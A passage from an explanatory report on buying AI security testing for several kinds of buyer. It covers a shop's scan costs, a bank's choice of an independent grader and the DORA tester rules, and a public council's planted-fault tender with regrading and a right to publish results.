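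Twelve scans a year at $11 each, with five hours of review per scan, would come to about $3,700. Three days of manual testing at an assumed $1,500 a day would add $4,500. The shop probably can't negotiate with a vendor that offers only standard terms, but it can protect itself by keeping a copy of the free software, saving every result on its own machines, and paying no more than a few months in advance.

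### A bank using several suppliers

A bank that runs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models needs to compare them, so its main testing tool should not belong to any of the three. The grader should come from a fourth supplier, perhaps as an open model that the bank runs on its own computers. The bank should check the grader against human labels for each target. Using a different grader for each target would avoid family bias but make the scores incomparable.

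The bank must also know where its data goes. Even a specialist vendor with no corporate owner may send every reply from the system it tests to be graded by a model from one of the bank's suppliers. Help Net Security reports that OWASP tells buyers to ask whether outside model providers receive their data. *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation & Qualitative Risk Assessment*, a questionnaire from FS-ISAC, which shares security information among financial companies, has sections on retention, deletion and the vendor's own suppliers.

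In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against critical live systems. It also regulates who may do the testing. *Digital operational resilience testing*, from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains that significant banks must use external testers, and other firms that use their own staff must hire outsiders for every third test. DORA's Article 27, reproduced in Cyberday's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*, requires contracts with external testers to ensure that handling the results, including storing and destroying them, creates no risk for the firm. Firms using internal testers need a regulator to verify that they have avoided conflicts of interest. These live tests do not replace a scan before release, but their contract terms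 are a good model for pre-release contracts.

American banks have less guidance. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from a US bank regulator, covers managing the risks of models, including those bought from vendors, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance is generally intended for banks with more than $30 billion. An American bank therefore has to set its own standard for testing an AI agent, and could borrow from DORA.

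### A public body that must show its evidence

A council that uses an agent to answer questions about benefits may have to defend its tests to auditors, journalists and people who received wrong answers. It should publish the scope and thresholds before testing and hire a third-party tester with no stake in the agent or its model.

The planted-fault trial can be part of the tender. Every bidder scans the same copies under the same limits, and the council publishes the scoring rule in advance, for instance five points for a critical fault, one for a minor one, and a deduction for each false alarm. The faults must stay secret until the last bidder has finished. The scores give the council a reason for its choice that a losing bidder can check.

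The *Procurement Guide* (2026) from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, recommends that public agencies' contracts make vendors propose measures of success and specify requirements for accuracy, reliability and consistency. A council hiring a tester should set some of those measures itself, because the tester will probably propose ones it does well on. The contract could require the vendor to find at least 14 of 20 planted faults and to state its grader's error rates on the council's own replies.

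The council should also have a second tester regrade a random 60 of the 600 probes, much as the researchers in Gujarat remeasured some of the plants. If the two testers disagree on more than a few, the council should publish both sets of verdicts. Its public report can describe the method, the number of attempts, the failures and the repairs without giving the exact wording of attacks that still work. A standard confidentiality clause could prevent the council from publishing even this much, so it needs a written right to publish before the first scan.
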